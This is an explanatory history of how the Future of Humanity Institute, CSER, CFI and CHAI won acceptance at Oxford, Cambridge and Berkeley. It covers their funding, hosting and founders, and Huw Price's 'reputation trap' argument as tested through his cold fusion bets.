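# How research centers on long-term AI risk gained acceptance at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley

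## The four centers and what acceptance by a university involves

Between 2005 and 2016, four research centers that studied the possibility of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence opened at three universities. Oxford hosted the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) until it closed in 2024. Cambridge hosts two, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is at the University of California, Berkeley. Many academics thought the subject too speculative for a university, so the centers had to win acceptance as a proper part of their universities. This acceptance, or legitimacy, can be judged by who hosts a center, funds it, hires for it, publishes its work and defends it.

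The four centers devoted very different shares of their work to AI. FHI spent its first few years largely on the ethics of human enhancement (raising human abilities with drugs or other technology), and AI became a primary research topic only from about 2011, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg worked at the institute, so he is well informed about it but not a neutral source. CSER works on biological and environmental risks as well as AI (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *About us*). According to the plan in the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, CFI deals only with AI but also covers its near-term effects. CHAI has the narrowest focus, which Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, gave as value alignment, meaning getting AI systems to learn and pursue what people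 really want. CHAI's main founding money came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

| Center | Opened | Founders | Host | First major funder | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Faculty of Philosophy | James Martin, through the Oxford school later named the Oxford Martin School | To understand and evaluate humanity's long-term prospects | Sandberg |
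| CSER, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, philosopher; Martin Rees, astronomer; Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), from 2013 | Jaan Tallinn | To study and reduce risks of human extinction or civilizational collapse | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| CFI, Cambridge | 2016 | Huw Price; Zoubin Ghahramani, machine learning researcher | Cambridge, with support from CRASSH | Leverhulme Trust, £10 million | To explore the opportunities and challenges of AI, short and long term | University of Cambridge |
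| CHAI, Berkeley | 2016 | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | Computer science | Open Philanthropy, $5,555,550 over five years | To research value alignment | Open Philanthropy; Conn |

Oxford took in FHI in 2005 as a small institute with a very broad brief. The centers' founding dates are a poor guide to when universities accepted AI risk as a subject.

The four centers are not independent cases, because a small group of people sought places for them at three universities, and each success helped with the next request. Price helped to found one Cambridge center, CSER, and directed the other, CFI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a manager at FHI, became CSER's first executive director and helped to develop the proposal that won CFI its grant. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, named Bostrom as the leader of CFI's Oxford branch and Russell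 as the leader of its Berkeley branch.

### Long-term AI risk, and why it looked speculative

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. This includes the risk that humans permanently lose control of their future, even if nobody dies, but might not include the risk of a war that killed a billion people if the survivors could rebuild. Long-term AI risk is the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI systems more capable than those that existed when the centers opened.

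The University of Cambridge explained the basic argument to lay readers in a 2012 article on the plan for CSER. The argument goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker and friend of Alan Turing, described an "intelligence explosion". If someone built a machine that was better than people at intellectual work, it could design a better machine, since designing machines is intellectual work, and its successor could do the same. Price and Tallinn added a reason to think that such a machine is possible. The human brain is a physical object that thinks and is small enough to fit inside a skull, so they saw no reason to assume that computers would fall short of it.

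An AI could pose this danger without being hostile. Price drew a comparison with gorillas, which are dying out because people arrange the environment to suit themselves, without any particular malice toward them. An AI more capable than people might affect them in the same way.

A skeptic could reject the argument at several points. Faster computers would not necessarily produce general intelligence. Each round of self-improvement might be harder than the one before, so that the intelligence explosion stalls. And a very capable machine might simply do as its owners ask. Price granted that nobody could predict the outcome with certainty, but argued that, given the stakes, somebody should study a risk that might be real and that nobody had examined properly.

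Before 2014, the year Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* appeared, scholars had very little evidence for checking the argument about long-term AI risk. The AI of the day did single tasks, such as recognizing faces or trading shares. The machines the argument concerned did not exist, so nobody could experiment on one or count past accidents. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) described how people who warn about new technology generally face novel, rare risks and scarce data, and cannot avoid some speculation.

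There was no agreed method either. FHI treated how to reason about very uncertain things as a research topic in itself. Sandberg describes one result from his work with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand on estimates of tiny risks, such as the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. They found that the possibility of a mistake in the calculation can contribute far more to the total risk than the calculated figure does. In an invented example, a physicist calculates the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster in the mistaken cases is even one in a thousand, those cases add one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the physicist's figure.

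That was respectable work on risk, but it began from a physical theory and a calculation that someone could correct. There was no comparable theory for machines smarter than people. According to Sandberg, AI practitioners doubted that AI safety had any real science in it, and FHI hired its first technical researchers on the subject only in 2011 and 2012. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the substantial formalization of the field to the mid-2010s. Even later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) described much of the thinking on existential risk from AI as informally written or non-technical. The complaint about method therefore had considerable merit when the centers opened and still had some merit afterward.

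The subject's associations with science fiction and transhumanism made matters worse. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Price conceded in 2012 that some of the ideas could seem like the stuff of science fiction. FHI's early papers on enhancement and its 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation (running a simulated human brain on a computer) dealt with favorite themes of transhumanism, a movement that wants people to use technology to outgrow their biological limits. A chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists CSER's founding among entries on the Singularity University and the Singularity Summit, which took their names from the idea of runaway technological change and had grown up outside ordinary academic life. Scholars who took up the subject risked the same associations, a hazard Price coined the term "reputation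 trap" to describe. Doubts persisted when CHAI launched. The news report *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (2016), on the launch, cited experts who saw no AI takeover on the horizon.

### How a center works inside a university

A university research center depends on a host department, the faculty or department that employs its staff, approves its hires and handles its money. From outside, the center can still look like a small independent organization because it has its own name, website and director. FHI's host was Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. CSER was based within CRASSH, as the University of Cambridge (2015) noted when the center advertised four new posts.

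An outside grant usually requires a principal investigator, the academic who applies for the money and answers for the work. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* page lists Price in that role for CSER's first large research project, which ran from October 2015 to September 2018. The University of California restricts the role by job title. According to the UCI School of Medicine's *PI Eligibility Guidance Tipsheet* (2026), the university-wide rule makes members of the Academic Senate (the professors' governing body) automatically eligible, along with a few other groups, such as adjunct professors on at least half time. Each proposal also needs approval from the department chair or research unit director, according to UCSF's *PI Status* page. To start a center, a donor and a founder from outside the university therefore need a professor whose department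 will approve the proposal.

Most of the researchers are on fixed-term contracts that end when the grant does. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Postdoctoral researcher* advertisement offered a fixed-term post, starting in autumn 2015, on a two-year project. FHI gave people contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that about 30% of them got an extension. He defends the practice, arguing that Oxford made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone and that short contracts let the institute take chances on unusual people. Short contracts also make a center easier for a university to accept, since the university promises nobody a career, but they leave few members with a permanent position from which to argue for the center.

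Hiring goes through appointment panels, and the center does not control who sits on them. Professors from outside FHI sat on its panels, and Sandberg recalls that some of the early hires had to be people whose output those professors could understand. Academic legibility is how easily scholars outside a center can judge its work by their own standards. A candidate with many philosophy papers is more legible in this sense than one with a brilliant blog and no doctorate, even if the director admires the blog.

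Universities also add a charge to grants, called overheads, for buildings, payroll, legal advice and other support. Government research funders generally pay a good part of it, while charities and private foundations often cap it or refuse to pay it. A center funded by gifts can therefore seem rich to its own staff but expensive to its host, because each new contract adds work for an administrator whose salary the gift may not cover.

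Oxford and Cambridge have colleges as well as faculties and departments. The University of Oxford's *How we are run* page describes four academic divisions, which contain the faculties and departments, and 36 self-governing colleges, most of whose governing fellows also hold university posts. The colleges are legally independent, according to the University of Oxford's *Organisational structure* page. Cambridge groups its faculties and departments into six Schools and has 31 autonomous colleges. According to the University of Cambridge's *How the University and Colleges work* page, committees of management drawn from several disciplines control its centers of studies.

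A senior scholar at Oxford or Cambridge often belongs to both the university and a college. Price held a university chair in philosophy and a fellowship at Trinity College, where Rees had been Master. A college can give a scholar rooms, dinners and prestige. But the university normally employs a center's researchers, and even a supportive college has no vote when a faculty board decides whether to approve a post.

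Berkeley has no equivalent (its "colleges", such as Engineering, are groups of departments). Authority runs from the department chair up to the campus chancellor, with the Academic Senate consulted along the way. Under the University of California's *Research Units* rules, a campus can create an organized research unit after Senate committees have reviewed it favorably and the administration has approved it. The chancellor can also approve a looser kind of center after consulting the Senate, and can set conditions such as periodic review. *Regents Policy 2307* requires the head of an organized unit to be a tenured professor unless the president of the university authorizes an exception. For units that span several campuses, outside money cannot be the sole ground for approval. A tenured computer scientist such as Russell starts from a strong position under these rules.

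### Five tests of legitimacy

A university can accept a center in one respect and hold back in another. Five tests keep these apart.

1. Permission to exist: some part of the university agrees to host the center. The bar can be low. Cambridge publicized CSER in November 2012, before the center had premises or long-term funding, and CRASSH agreed to host it only in the months that followed, as *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* recounts.
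2. Money. A competitive grant, which a funder awards after experts have compared rival proposals, is better evidence of acceptance than a gift from a donor who already favors the work. CSER's first big application, to the European Research Council, ranked highly and failed in the last round, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER funding update new sponsors*. Private donors kept the center going in the meantime.
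3. The power to hire: whether the center can appoint the people it wants, at the speed it needs, for long enough to matter.
4. Acceptance of the work by peers. It matters which peers, and which work. FHI counted 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, a remarkable number for a director and about three salaried researchers. But enhancement was a main theme in those years and some of the research was there to satisfy grants, so the total is weak evidence that anyone accepted its ideas about AI.
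5. The institution's willingness to defend the center or boast of it. Boasting is easy when there is a large check to announce, and Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* duly publicized both its Fellow's new center and the £10 million behind it. Standing by a center that colleagues or newspapers are mocking costs more and is better evidence.

FHI had permission to operate at Oxford and ample money, but it could not hire all the researchers it could fund. In 2018, when the institute had been at Oxford for 13 years, Open Philanthropy made it a grant of £13.3 million. Sandberg reports that the donation behind the grant was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI grew to around 40 staff, but a large part of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze it altogether. Sandberg writes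 from the institute's side, and the faculty might describe these limits on hiring as prudence.

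## Why the subject was disreputable, and the plan to change that

In spring 2012, while planning CSER with Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, Huw Price remarked to Rees that people saw some of the topics they wanted the center to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered, because a bad reputation might be keeping serious risks from getting the attention they deserved. From then on, by Price's account, the founders planned to use the standing of Cambridge and of their distinguished supporters to offset the poor reputation of these neglected subjects and make them more respectable.

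Price published this account about ten years after the conversation, so the gist is probably more reliable than the wording. But an episode from February 2012 gives similar evidence. Price had arranged for Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy to invite Tallinn, whose main worry was AI, to give a public lecture. As a co-founder of Skype, Tallinn was an obvious choice to lecture on technology, but according to Price's *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024), some of the staff there feared that his topic was too "way out" for their Distinguished Lecture series.

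The founders did not claim to know that every neglected risk was real. Once the subjects were being seriously discussed, CSER would also help work out which ones needed attention and which ones scientists could safely set aside.

### How a reputation trap works

Price developed the idea of a reputation trap while following cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than any chemical process could explain. They concluded that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, was happening at about room temperature. Many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce the result. Within a year or so mainstream scientists regarded the claim as debunked, though a few researchers at respectable laboratories kept working on it. Price wrote about the case in the online magazine *Aeon*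 in 2015, and his account of the trap has four steps.

It starts when a subject gets a bad name, which may be deserved. Price accepts that Fleischmann and Pons arguably earned theirs by going to the press so early.

The subject's bad reputation then spreads to anyone who examines it with an open mind. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory that resumed work on cold fusion, said the work "was considered a career ender" for others who had tried it over the years. Careful people therefore avoid such subjects, whatever they privately think of them.

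That leaves the subject to people whose reputations have already suffered, and outsiders discount their reports. Two senior Swedish physicists who proposed a mechanism for cold fusion in 2015 said that a journal's editors had declined to send their paper out for review, and that even an archive for unreviewed papers had refused it. Price calls the reasoning circular. Scientists ignore new results because they "know" cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they know this because others failed to get results in 1989.

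Finally, the community cannot ask whether it has put its barriers in the wrong place, because anyone who asks looks like a sympathizer. Price experienced this in a small way when a journalist proposed a version of his essay for a 2017 collection of Australian science writing and a physicist on the committee vetoed it. The essay was as much about how scientists treat unpopular ideas as about cold fusion.

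Each of these incidents also has a more ordinary explanation. Editors turn away many papers without review, and the physicist may simply have thought the essay was wrong. Price grants that reputation is useful in science. He follows the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists normally work within a shared framework and resist challenges to it, and that this resistance keeps ordinary research stable. His complaint is about the special cases in which wrongly dismissing an idea would have very serious consequences.

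Long-term AI risk fits the first two steps well. It had a bad name because of its links with science fiction, and the worry about Tallinn's lecture suggests that people feared for their own reputations if they were associated with it. The third step fits less well, because cold fusion researchers complained that nobody would look at their measurements, while people studying AI risk had hardly any measurements. There is also little evidence that AI researchers were caught in the trap, since Price offers anecdotes rather than, say, a count of people whose careers suffered. He and Rees were too senior and well established to risk losing their jobs over the subject, which was part of what made them useful as a counterweight.

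### A research project on reputation

CSER went on to study the problem of reputation itself. The Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded $2,744,668 for the center's first large project, and one of its five subprojects, "Extreme risk and the culture of science", examined how scientists treat unconventional ideas. In its application, CSER argued that anyone looking for extreme risks has to consider a wide range of ideas at first, and that science is bad at this because researchers are under pressure to stay within the current framework. It conceded that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have later proved right. Science usually sorts good ideas from bad eventually, but a delay of decades could be disastrous when the idea is a warning of catastrophe.

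According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, these risks were difficult to assess because they had received little serious scientific attention. A skeptic would say that scientists had given them little attention because they were so difficult to assess. Both can be true. Money and prestige should produce better knowledge within a few years if neglect is the main cause, but they may only produce more papers if the difficulty lies in the subject itself.

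In April 2017 the subproject led to a workshop at Trinity College, "Risk and the Culture of Science". CSER ran it with When Experts Disagree, a University College Dublin project in which scientists and philosophers studied disagreement among experts. The speakers included philosophers of science and people the organizers called "mavericks", who described how reputation had affected their work on nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and cold fusion. CSER hoped the meeting would be the first step toward a "maverick room", a safe space for people with fringe ideas.

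This posed some danger to a center that wanted to make AI risk respectable. A workshop on unfairly shunned ideas will also attract people whose colleagues shun them for good reasons, and this one put AI risk on the same program as cold fusion. But the research question was how scientists treat fringe ideas, so the workshop had to invite some people who held them.

Maria Baghramian, who worked on the Dublin project, gave a less dramatic explanation in *Trust in Science* (2017) of why scientists avoid such subjects. Researchers need to appear trustworthy to get money and access to facilities, and panels of their peers often decide who gets them. She argued that this makes scientists wary of risky and creative work. A researcher who expects a cautious panel may propose something safer even if nobody has ridiculed the riskier idea.

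Price's recommendations, published in 2022, mostly concern manners and habits of thought. He wanted scientists to adopt a catchphrase such as "high stakes/low bar", to understand how reputation affects their reactions, and to be humble about confident beliefs outside their expertise. He also wanted to discourage "epistemic slurs" such as "crank" and "crackpot", which express contempt for a person as well as disagreement with a claim. He anticipated the objection that this would make it harder to keep bad science out, and replied that it was not clear this would be bad. He thought that separating good science from bad was important but did not justify every method of doing it.

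### The argument from unequal costs

The case for lending a university's name to a doubtful subject depends on comparing two kinds of mistake: spending time and money on a danger that turns out to be unreal (a false positive), and dismissing one that turns out to be real (a false negative). Price took much of his thinking on this from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who spoke at the workshop. In her examples, an emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so much worse, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both cases the amount of evidence people demand depends on which error would do more harm.

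Douglas argued that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong, as everyone else has to. In a CSER lecture the same month, *Responsibility and Inequality in a Risky World* (2017), she added that experts can share this responsibility but never hand over all of it.

A simple calculation shows how the argument supports a research center. Suppose that a center costs C, that a catastrophe would cost L, and that the catastrophe has a probability p. Suppose also that the center's work removes a fraction r of that probability. Without the center, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L. The difference is p × r × L, so the center pays for itself when

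p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L).

In an invented example, the center costs £10 million, the catastrophe would cost £100 trillion, and the center removes one thousandth of the risk. Then r × L is £100 billion, so the center is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above £10 million divided by £100 billion, or 1 in 10,000. Someone who thought the catastrophe very unlikely, say 1 in 1,000, could still conclude that the center was well worth the money.

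This is a good answer to a colleague who says a university should ignore AI risk because it will probably never happen. But nobody can measure p for machines that nobody has built. The fraction r is just as hard to measure and gets less attention. Price's catchphrase covers how bad and how likely a disaster is, but not whether research would make it less likely, and the result depends heavily on that. If the center removes only a millionth of the risk, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. If it removes one ten-millionth, the center breaks even only if catastrophe is otherwise certain. And if its warnings attracted talented people into building the dangerous technology, r would be negative and no value of p would justify the expense.

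The same calculation would also justify many bad ideas. With the invented figures, the only test is whether p × r is more than one in ten million. An inventor might ask for £10 million for a machine to protect the Earth from a hostile signal from space. The loss would be at least as great, and no committee could show that the machine's chance of saving the world was one in a hundred million rather than one in ten million. Funding a thousand such inventors would cost £10 billion. A funder therefore has to judge which dangers are plausible, which requires the ordinary scientific judgment whose reliability Price was questioning. It also has to compare the center with other uses of the same £10 million, since a project can be better than doing nothing and still be a poor choice.

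The argument is more convincing as a case for initial research. A few years of research cost little compared with regulating an industry or halting a technology, and they may show whether more work is worthwhile. Price similarly says he is much more confident that AI risk should be studied than he is about what the research will find. But the cost stays low only if people are prepared to stop when the results are disappointing.

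### Cold fusion as a test of the plan

Price applied the same reasoning to cold fusion, where the serious mistake would be to miss a new source of clean energy. His interest revived in 2011, when a physicist friend joked about two improbable claims from Italy. One laboratory had reported that neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, traveled faster than light. Andrea Rossi, an engineer from Bologna, said his E-Cat reactor was producing useful amounts of heat by cold fusion. The friend thought the neutrino claim more likely, because respectable scientists had done the work, while Rossi worked alone and had a checkered past. Price thought the physics favored Rossi, because faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn relativity, while Rossi needed only an unknown way of releasing energy that everyone agreed was there. They bet a dinner on it and agreed to split it if both claims proved false.

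The neutrino claim soon failed because the respectable team behind it had not tightened an optical lead. By late 2015 Price thought Rossi's claim was holding up well. Swedish and Italian physicists had twice reported large amounts of excess heat from his device, he had obtained a US patent, and a North Carolina businessman, Tom Darden, was backing him. Price wrote in *Aeon* that this evidence was not conclusive and that fraud or a persistent measurement error was still conceivable.

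The biologist Jerry Coyne replied within days on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015). He argued that cold fusion was discredited because replications had failed and the gamma rays that fusion should produce were absent. He denied that the incentives kept people away, since the first person to confirm the effect would win a Nobel Prize. He also repeated the physicist Ethan Siegel's criticism of the second test of Rossi's device. Rossi had helped load the fuel, start the reactor, shut it down and remove the fuel, and several of the supposedly independent testers had worked on his devices before.

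A year-long test of Rossi's largest reactor ended in spring 2016, and the expert appointed to validate it reported that the reactor put out many times more energy as heat than it took in. Darden's company, Industrial Heat, was not convinced and declined to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, then dropped the case in 2017 as part of a settlement. Neither the material from the lawsuit nor a demonstration Price attended in Stockholm that November gave him much confidence. By 2019 he accepted that Rossi had not proved his claims, and wrote of "evidence of dishonesty", especially toward Industrial Heat. He still thought Rossi might have something. But the friend's distrust of a lone engineer with a checkered past had been a better guide than Price's reasoning about the physics.

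Price's colleagues reacted much as his theory predicts. Some wondered what the essay would do to his reputation, and even friends objected with "considerable vehemence". Under Coyne's post, a reader who admired Price's work on the philosophy of time wrote that it was a shame about him. Coyne pointed out Price's role at CSER and the Templeton money behind the essay, and suspected that the foundation liked it because it disparaged the scientific establishment. Price's interest in one disreputable subject gave critics a reason to distrust a center that was trying to make another subject respectable. He still became academic director of CFI in 2016, the year after the essay appeared, though a junior researcher without a Cambridge chair could not have counted on their career surviving.

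Most of the critics accepted that a small chance of a great loss deserves attention, but they thought cold fusion did not have even a small chance of working. Price suggested that nobody should object to an investigation if the chance was 5%, and several critics took bets with him on a higher standard. He would win if, after three years, either Rossi or another company, Brillouin Energy, had produced enough evidence to make it more likely than not that its device worked. The winnings would go to research on existential risk, so these opponents were hardly hostile to CSER's subject. Three physicists judged the bets and in 2019 found against Price on both companies, though they were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that cold fusion deserved serious attention.

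Price replied to his critics that a failure to replicate is always provisional, so later positive results should get a fair hearing. That is true, but a long series of failures can still make it reasonable to expect another. He also argued that people outside the field should defer to experts who had examined the evidence. Of 18 reviewers whom the US Department of Energy consulted in 2004, one was completely convinced that there was evidence of nuclear reactions, and a third of the panel was at least somewhat convinced. This shows that the question was not absurd, but the share of experts who believe something is not the probability that it is true, and most of these reviewers remained unconvinced.

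His most ambitious reply was that the critics were at fault even if cold fusion turns out to be false, just as a reckless driver is at fault even if nobody gets hurt. This argument works against a critic who never considered the consequences of being wrong, but not against one who did and still put the chances of cold fusion being real close to zero. In 2023 he brought a similar charge against the journal *Nature* over AI.

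The case also offers some evidence on whether a counterweight works. From 2014 Google funded university research on cold fusion, and in 2019 the researchers reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effect. Price describes the scientific results as mainly negative and the effect on the field's reputation as "immediate and strongly positive". Major laboratories could now say openly that they worked on cold fusion. The European Union funded two large projects, both of which cited Google's interest in their first public statements, and a US government agency awarded $10 million. Price considers this a success, and it does show how prestige can open up a neglected subject. But the field's reputation improved even though the experiments had found no evidence of cold fusion, so the growing respectability of AI risk after Cambridge took it up is only weak evidence that the worries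 were correct.

### No procedure for dropping a subject

The founders meant CSER to sort neglected risks as well as promote them, so the plan needed a way to return a subject to the fringe if it did not deserve attention. In the part of the Templeton application that Price published, CSER acknowledged that many of the possibilities might turn out to be negligible, but it did not specify a probability below which the center would drop one, a review date or who would decide. The description in CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* gives the aim as a systematic approach to identifying, managing and mitigating extreme risks, and does not mention how to discard one either.

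The project's publications include work on structured expert judgment, in which specialists investigate a question, discuss it and give estimates that researchers then combine. A center could use this method to rank risks and stop studying those ranked lowest. But a low estimate would not force anyone to drop a subject, and the people best placed to drop it would be researchers whose posts depended on it.

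Price's bets came closer to a real procedure than anything in the plan, because they had a deadline, a standard of evidence and outside judges. He did not give up on cold fusion when he lost, because the judges had ruled on whether the devices probably worked, and he had always said that the field needed only a small chance of success to deserve attention. If the required chance is small enough, almost any failure leaves the probability above it. By 2022 he was more confident than before, and gave at least 80% credence to the Japanese company Clean Planet's claims that its devices produced heat no chemical process could explain.

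The difficulty is greater for AI risk. Independent testers can measure whether a cold fusion reactor produces excess heat. In 2012 there was nothing to test with AI, and if nothing went wrong for ten years, a believer could reasonably answer that the dangerous machines were still to come. CSER could therefore raise the subject's standing without facing the kind of test that Rossi failed.

In 2015 Price asked whether scientists could avoid harmful reputation traps "without opening the floodgates", and said he was not sure. His 2022 recommendations would all make it easier for an unpopular idea to get a hearing, but none deals with what to do when an idea has had its hearing and failed. That was left to the usual university processes, in which grants end and reviewers reject papers. These can stop a weak line of research, but a donor who already believes in the danger can keep it going for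 a long time.

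## What Rees, Price and Russell each contributed

The plan to offset the subject's bad reputation needed champions, senior academics who would lend their personal standing to a center and speak for it to colleagues, funders and the public. CSER had Martin Rees, an astronomer, and Huw Price, a philosopher. CHAI later had Stuart Russell, the only one of the three who could speak about AI as an expert.

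### Martin Rees

Rees was 70 when Cambridge announced CSER in 2012, and he had held several of the highest offices open to a British scientist. CARTA, a Californian research center on human origins, lists them in its biography of him. He became Cambridge's Plumian Professor of Astronomy in 1973 and directed its Institute of Astronomy for ten years. He was Master of Trinity College from 2004 to 2012 and President of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010. He also sat in the House of Lords and had the honorary title of Astronomer Royal, which he kept for 30 years, according to UKRI's *STFC’s Executive Chair appointed as new Astronomer Royal*.

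Rees needed no persuading that civilization was at risk. In *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*, he gave it an even chance of surviving the 21st century, as Illing (2018) recalled in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*. The forecast does not seem to have hurt his career, since he took up his posts at Trinity and the Royal Society within the next two years. This counts slightly against the theory of the reputation trap, unless his eminence protected him.

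In a 2017 interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Rees explained why a cosmologist would take up the subject. When he was younger, he had known some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb, including Joseph Rotblat and Hans Bethe, who spent much of their later lives trying to control nuclear weapons. He thought scientists in other fields had the same duty to try to control what they helped create. As an astronomer, he also thought in long timescales. The sun has about six billion years left, so he saw no reason to think that humans are the end point of evolution, and a catastrophe this century could cut off a very long future.

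Rees mostly gave CSER attention and access. He believed that politicians look no further than the next election unless the press and their voters push them, so scientists have to create public concern. His example was a 2014 meeting on climate and sustainability at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, on whose council he sat. He thought it had influenced the pope's encyclical on climate, which helped produce agreement at the Paris climate conference. Nobody can really check how much the meeting contributed to that agreement, but few academics were in a position to make such a claim.

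Rees was not always treated respectfully, despite his titles. When the website io9 interviewed him about the Cambridge project, it introduced him as a modern Chicken Little, under a headline about the Astronomer Royal's plan to save humanity from extinction.

Rees could not vouch for the danger from AI. He most feared the misuse of biotechnology, followed in the short term by cyberattacks. He told an interviewer that a computer takeover was possible and worth thinking about, but he sided with those who thought it "rather remote in the future". His support is strong evidence that a very distinguished scientist wanted a center on extreme risks, but much weaker evidence about the danger from AI.

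### Huw Price

Price came to the subject by accident. He had made his career at the University of Sydney, where he held the Challis chair of philosophy and directed the Centre for Time from 2002 to 2012, according to his CSER profile. He wrote books on truth, time and causation, and was a Fellow of the British Academy and a past president of the Australasian Association of Philosophy. He was well known among philosophers, but not for work on dangerous technology.

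In the summer of 2011, Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013) described the ride in a *New York Times* article, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. He had heard of the intelligence explosion, but had never met anyone who considered it so pressing, let alone someone with a successful career in software. He was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge and already knew Rees. He thought he could be "a kind of catalyst between these two activists, and their respective circles", meaning Rees and Tallinn.

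That introduction was probably Price's most important contribution. Tallinn had money and conviction but no university post, and Rees had warned about catastrophe for years without starting a center. Price had a Cambridge chair and was willing to do the organizing. When he took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand and thank him for Skype, which kept them in touch with distant grandchildren. They were not endorsing his views on AI, but the dinner was an easier way for him to meet Cambridge professors than a lecture on the dangers of AI.

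Price also argued in the article that AI risk should be taken seriously. He described human intelligence as the product of biological limits and accidents. A brain has to pass through a birth canal and run on a modest supply of food, and evolution had to build it from what was already there. Yet this intelligence is the reason people dominate other species, and it has stayed more or less constant for thousands of years. Price argued that this constancy has kept human life recognizable, and that it will end if technology escapes those limits.

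He then answered three objections. The first was that nobody can define intelligence. Price replied that what matters is what intelligence does, which is largely to control the environment, and that machines might come to do this better than people. The second was that computers will always lack something human. He said that may be true, but an automated furniture factory does not have to write philosophy to take over resources that people need. The third was AI's disappointing record. Price asked those who raised it how far up the evolutionary ladder a machine could get, whether to a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they stopped, they would have to name the next thing that biology did and no machine could do, and he had no idea what that might be.

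This is a philosopher's argument that needs no expertise in AI, and it is effective against people who call the danger impossible. It is little help in judging when such machines might arrive or whether scholars in Cambridge could do anything useful about them beforehand. An AI researcher might reasonably have doubted that they could. Price himself was cautious and had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi.

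Once CSER existed, Price saw his job as bringing people together, which he told the Templeton interviewer he sometimes called "academic engineering". In the same series of interviews, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the center's executive director, named as advisers the economist Partha Dasgupta and the conservation scientist Bill Sutherland, both at Cambridge, who guided its work on the loss of species. He also named Russell, at Berkeley, and Nick Bostrom, at Oxford. Aeon reported in a profile of Bostrom that Stephen Hawking was an adviser too.

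CSER's range of subjects helped it gain support, because people could back it without agreeing about AI. One Cambridge zoologist told Price that he worried most about deadly designer bacteria and that the danger from AI seemed comparatively far-fetched, but he could still approve of a center that studied both. The list of advisers therefore shows that many eminent scholars wanted research on catastrophe, but only a few were vouching for AI risk in particular.

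All this seems to have changed how people in Cambridge treated the subject. Some staff at the Centre for Science and Policy had worried about hosting Tallinn's lecture. Two years later, he appeared with Price and Rees at a free public talk in Lady Mitchell Hall, one of the university's large lecture theaters. Talks.cam's *Existential Risk* (2014) listed the talk among the university's philosophy events. By 2017 Robert Doubleday, the executive director of the Centre for Science and Policy, was advising CSER on its largest project. The champions do not deserve all the credit, because there had been other developments in the meantime, including rapid progress in AI and the success of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

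CFI grew out of CSER, and Price was its academic director from 2016 to 2021. He compared CFI's wider question, how to get the best from AI, to designing a self-driving car. People want the car to take them safely from A to B, but with AI nobody yet knows where B is. Some critics asked how Cambridge could open a center on the future of intelligence when nobody knew what intelligence was, and Price gave them the same answer as in the *New York Times*. Scholars who cared about AI but had no interest in talk of extinction could also work on the wider question.

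Price could only refer technical questions to others. Asked in 2017 about progress in making AI safe, he said he was not well qualified to describe it and recommended Russell's group at Berkeley. His interest in cold fusion was also a liability that Rees did not have.

### Stuart Russell

Russell held a chair in computer science at Berkeley and wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, which Conn described as the standard textbook for AI students. AI researchers could dismiss Rees as an astronomer speaking outside his field, but it was harder for them to claim that Russell did not understand AI, especially if they had learned it from his book.

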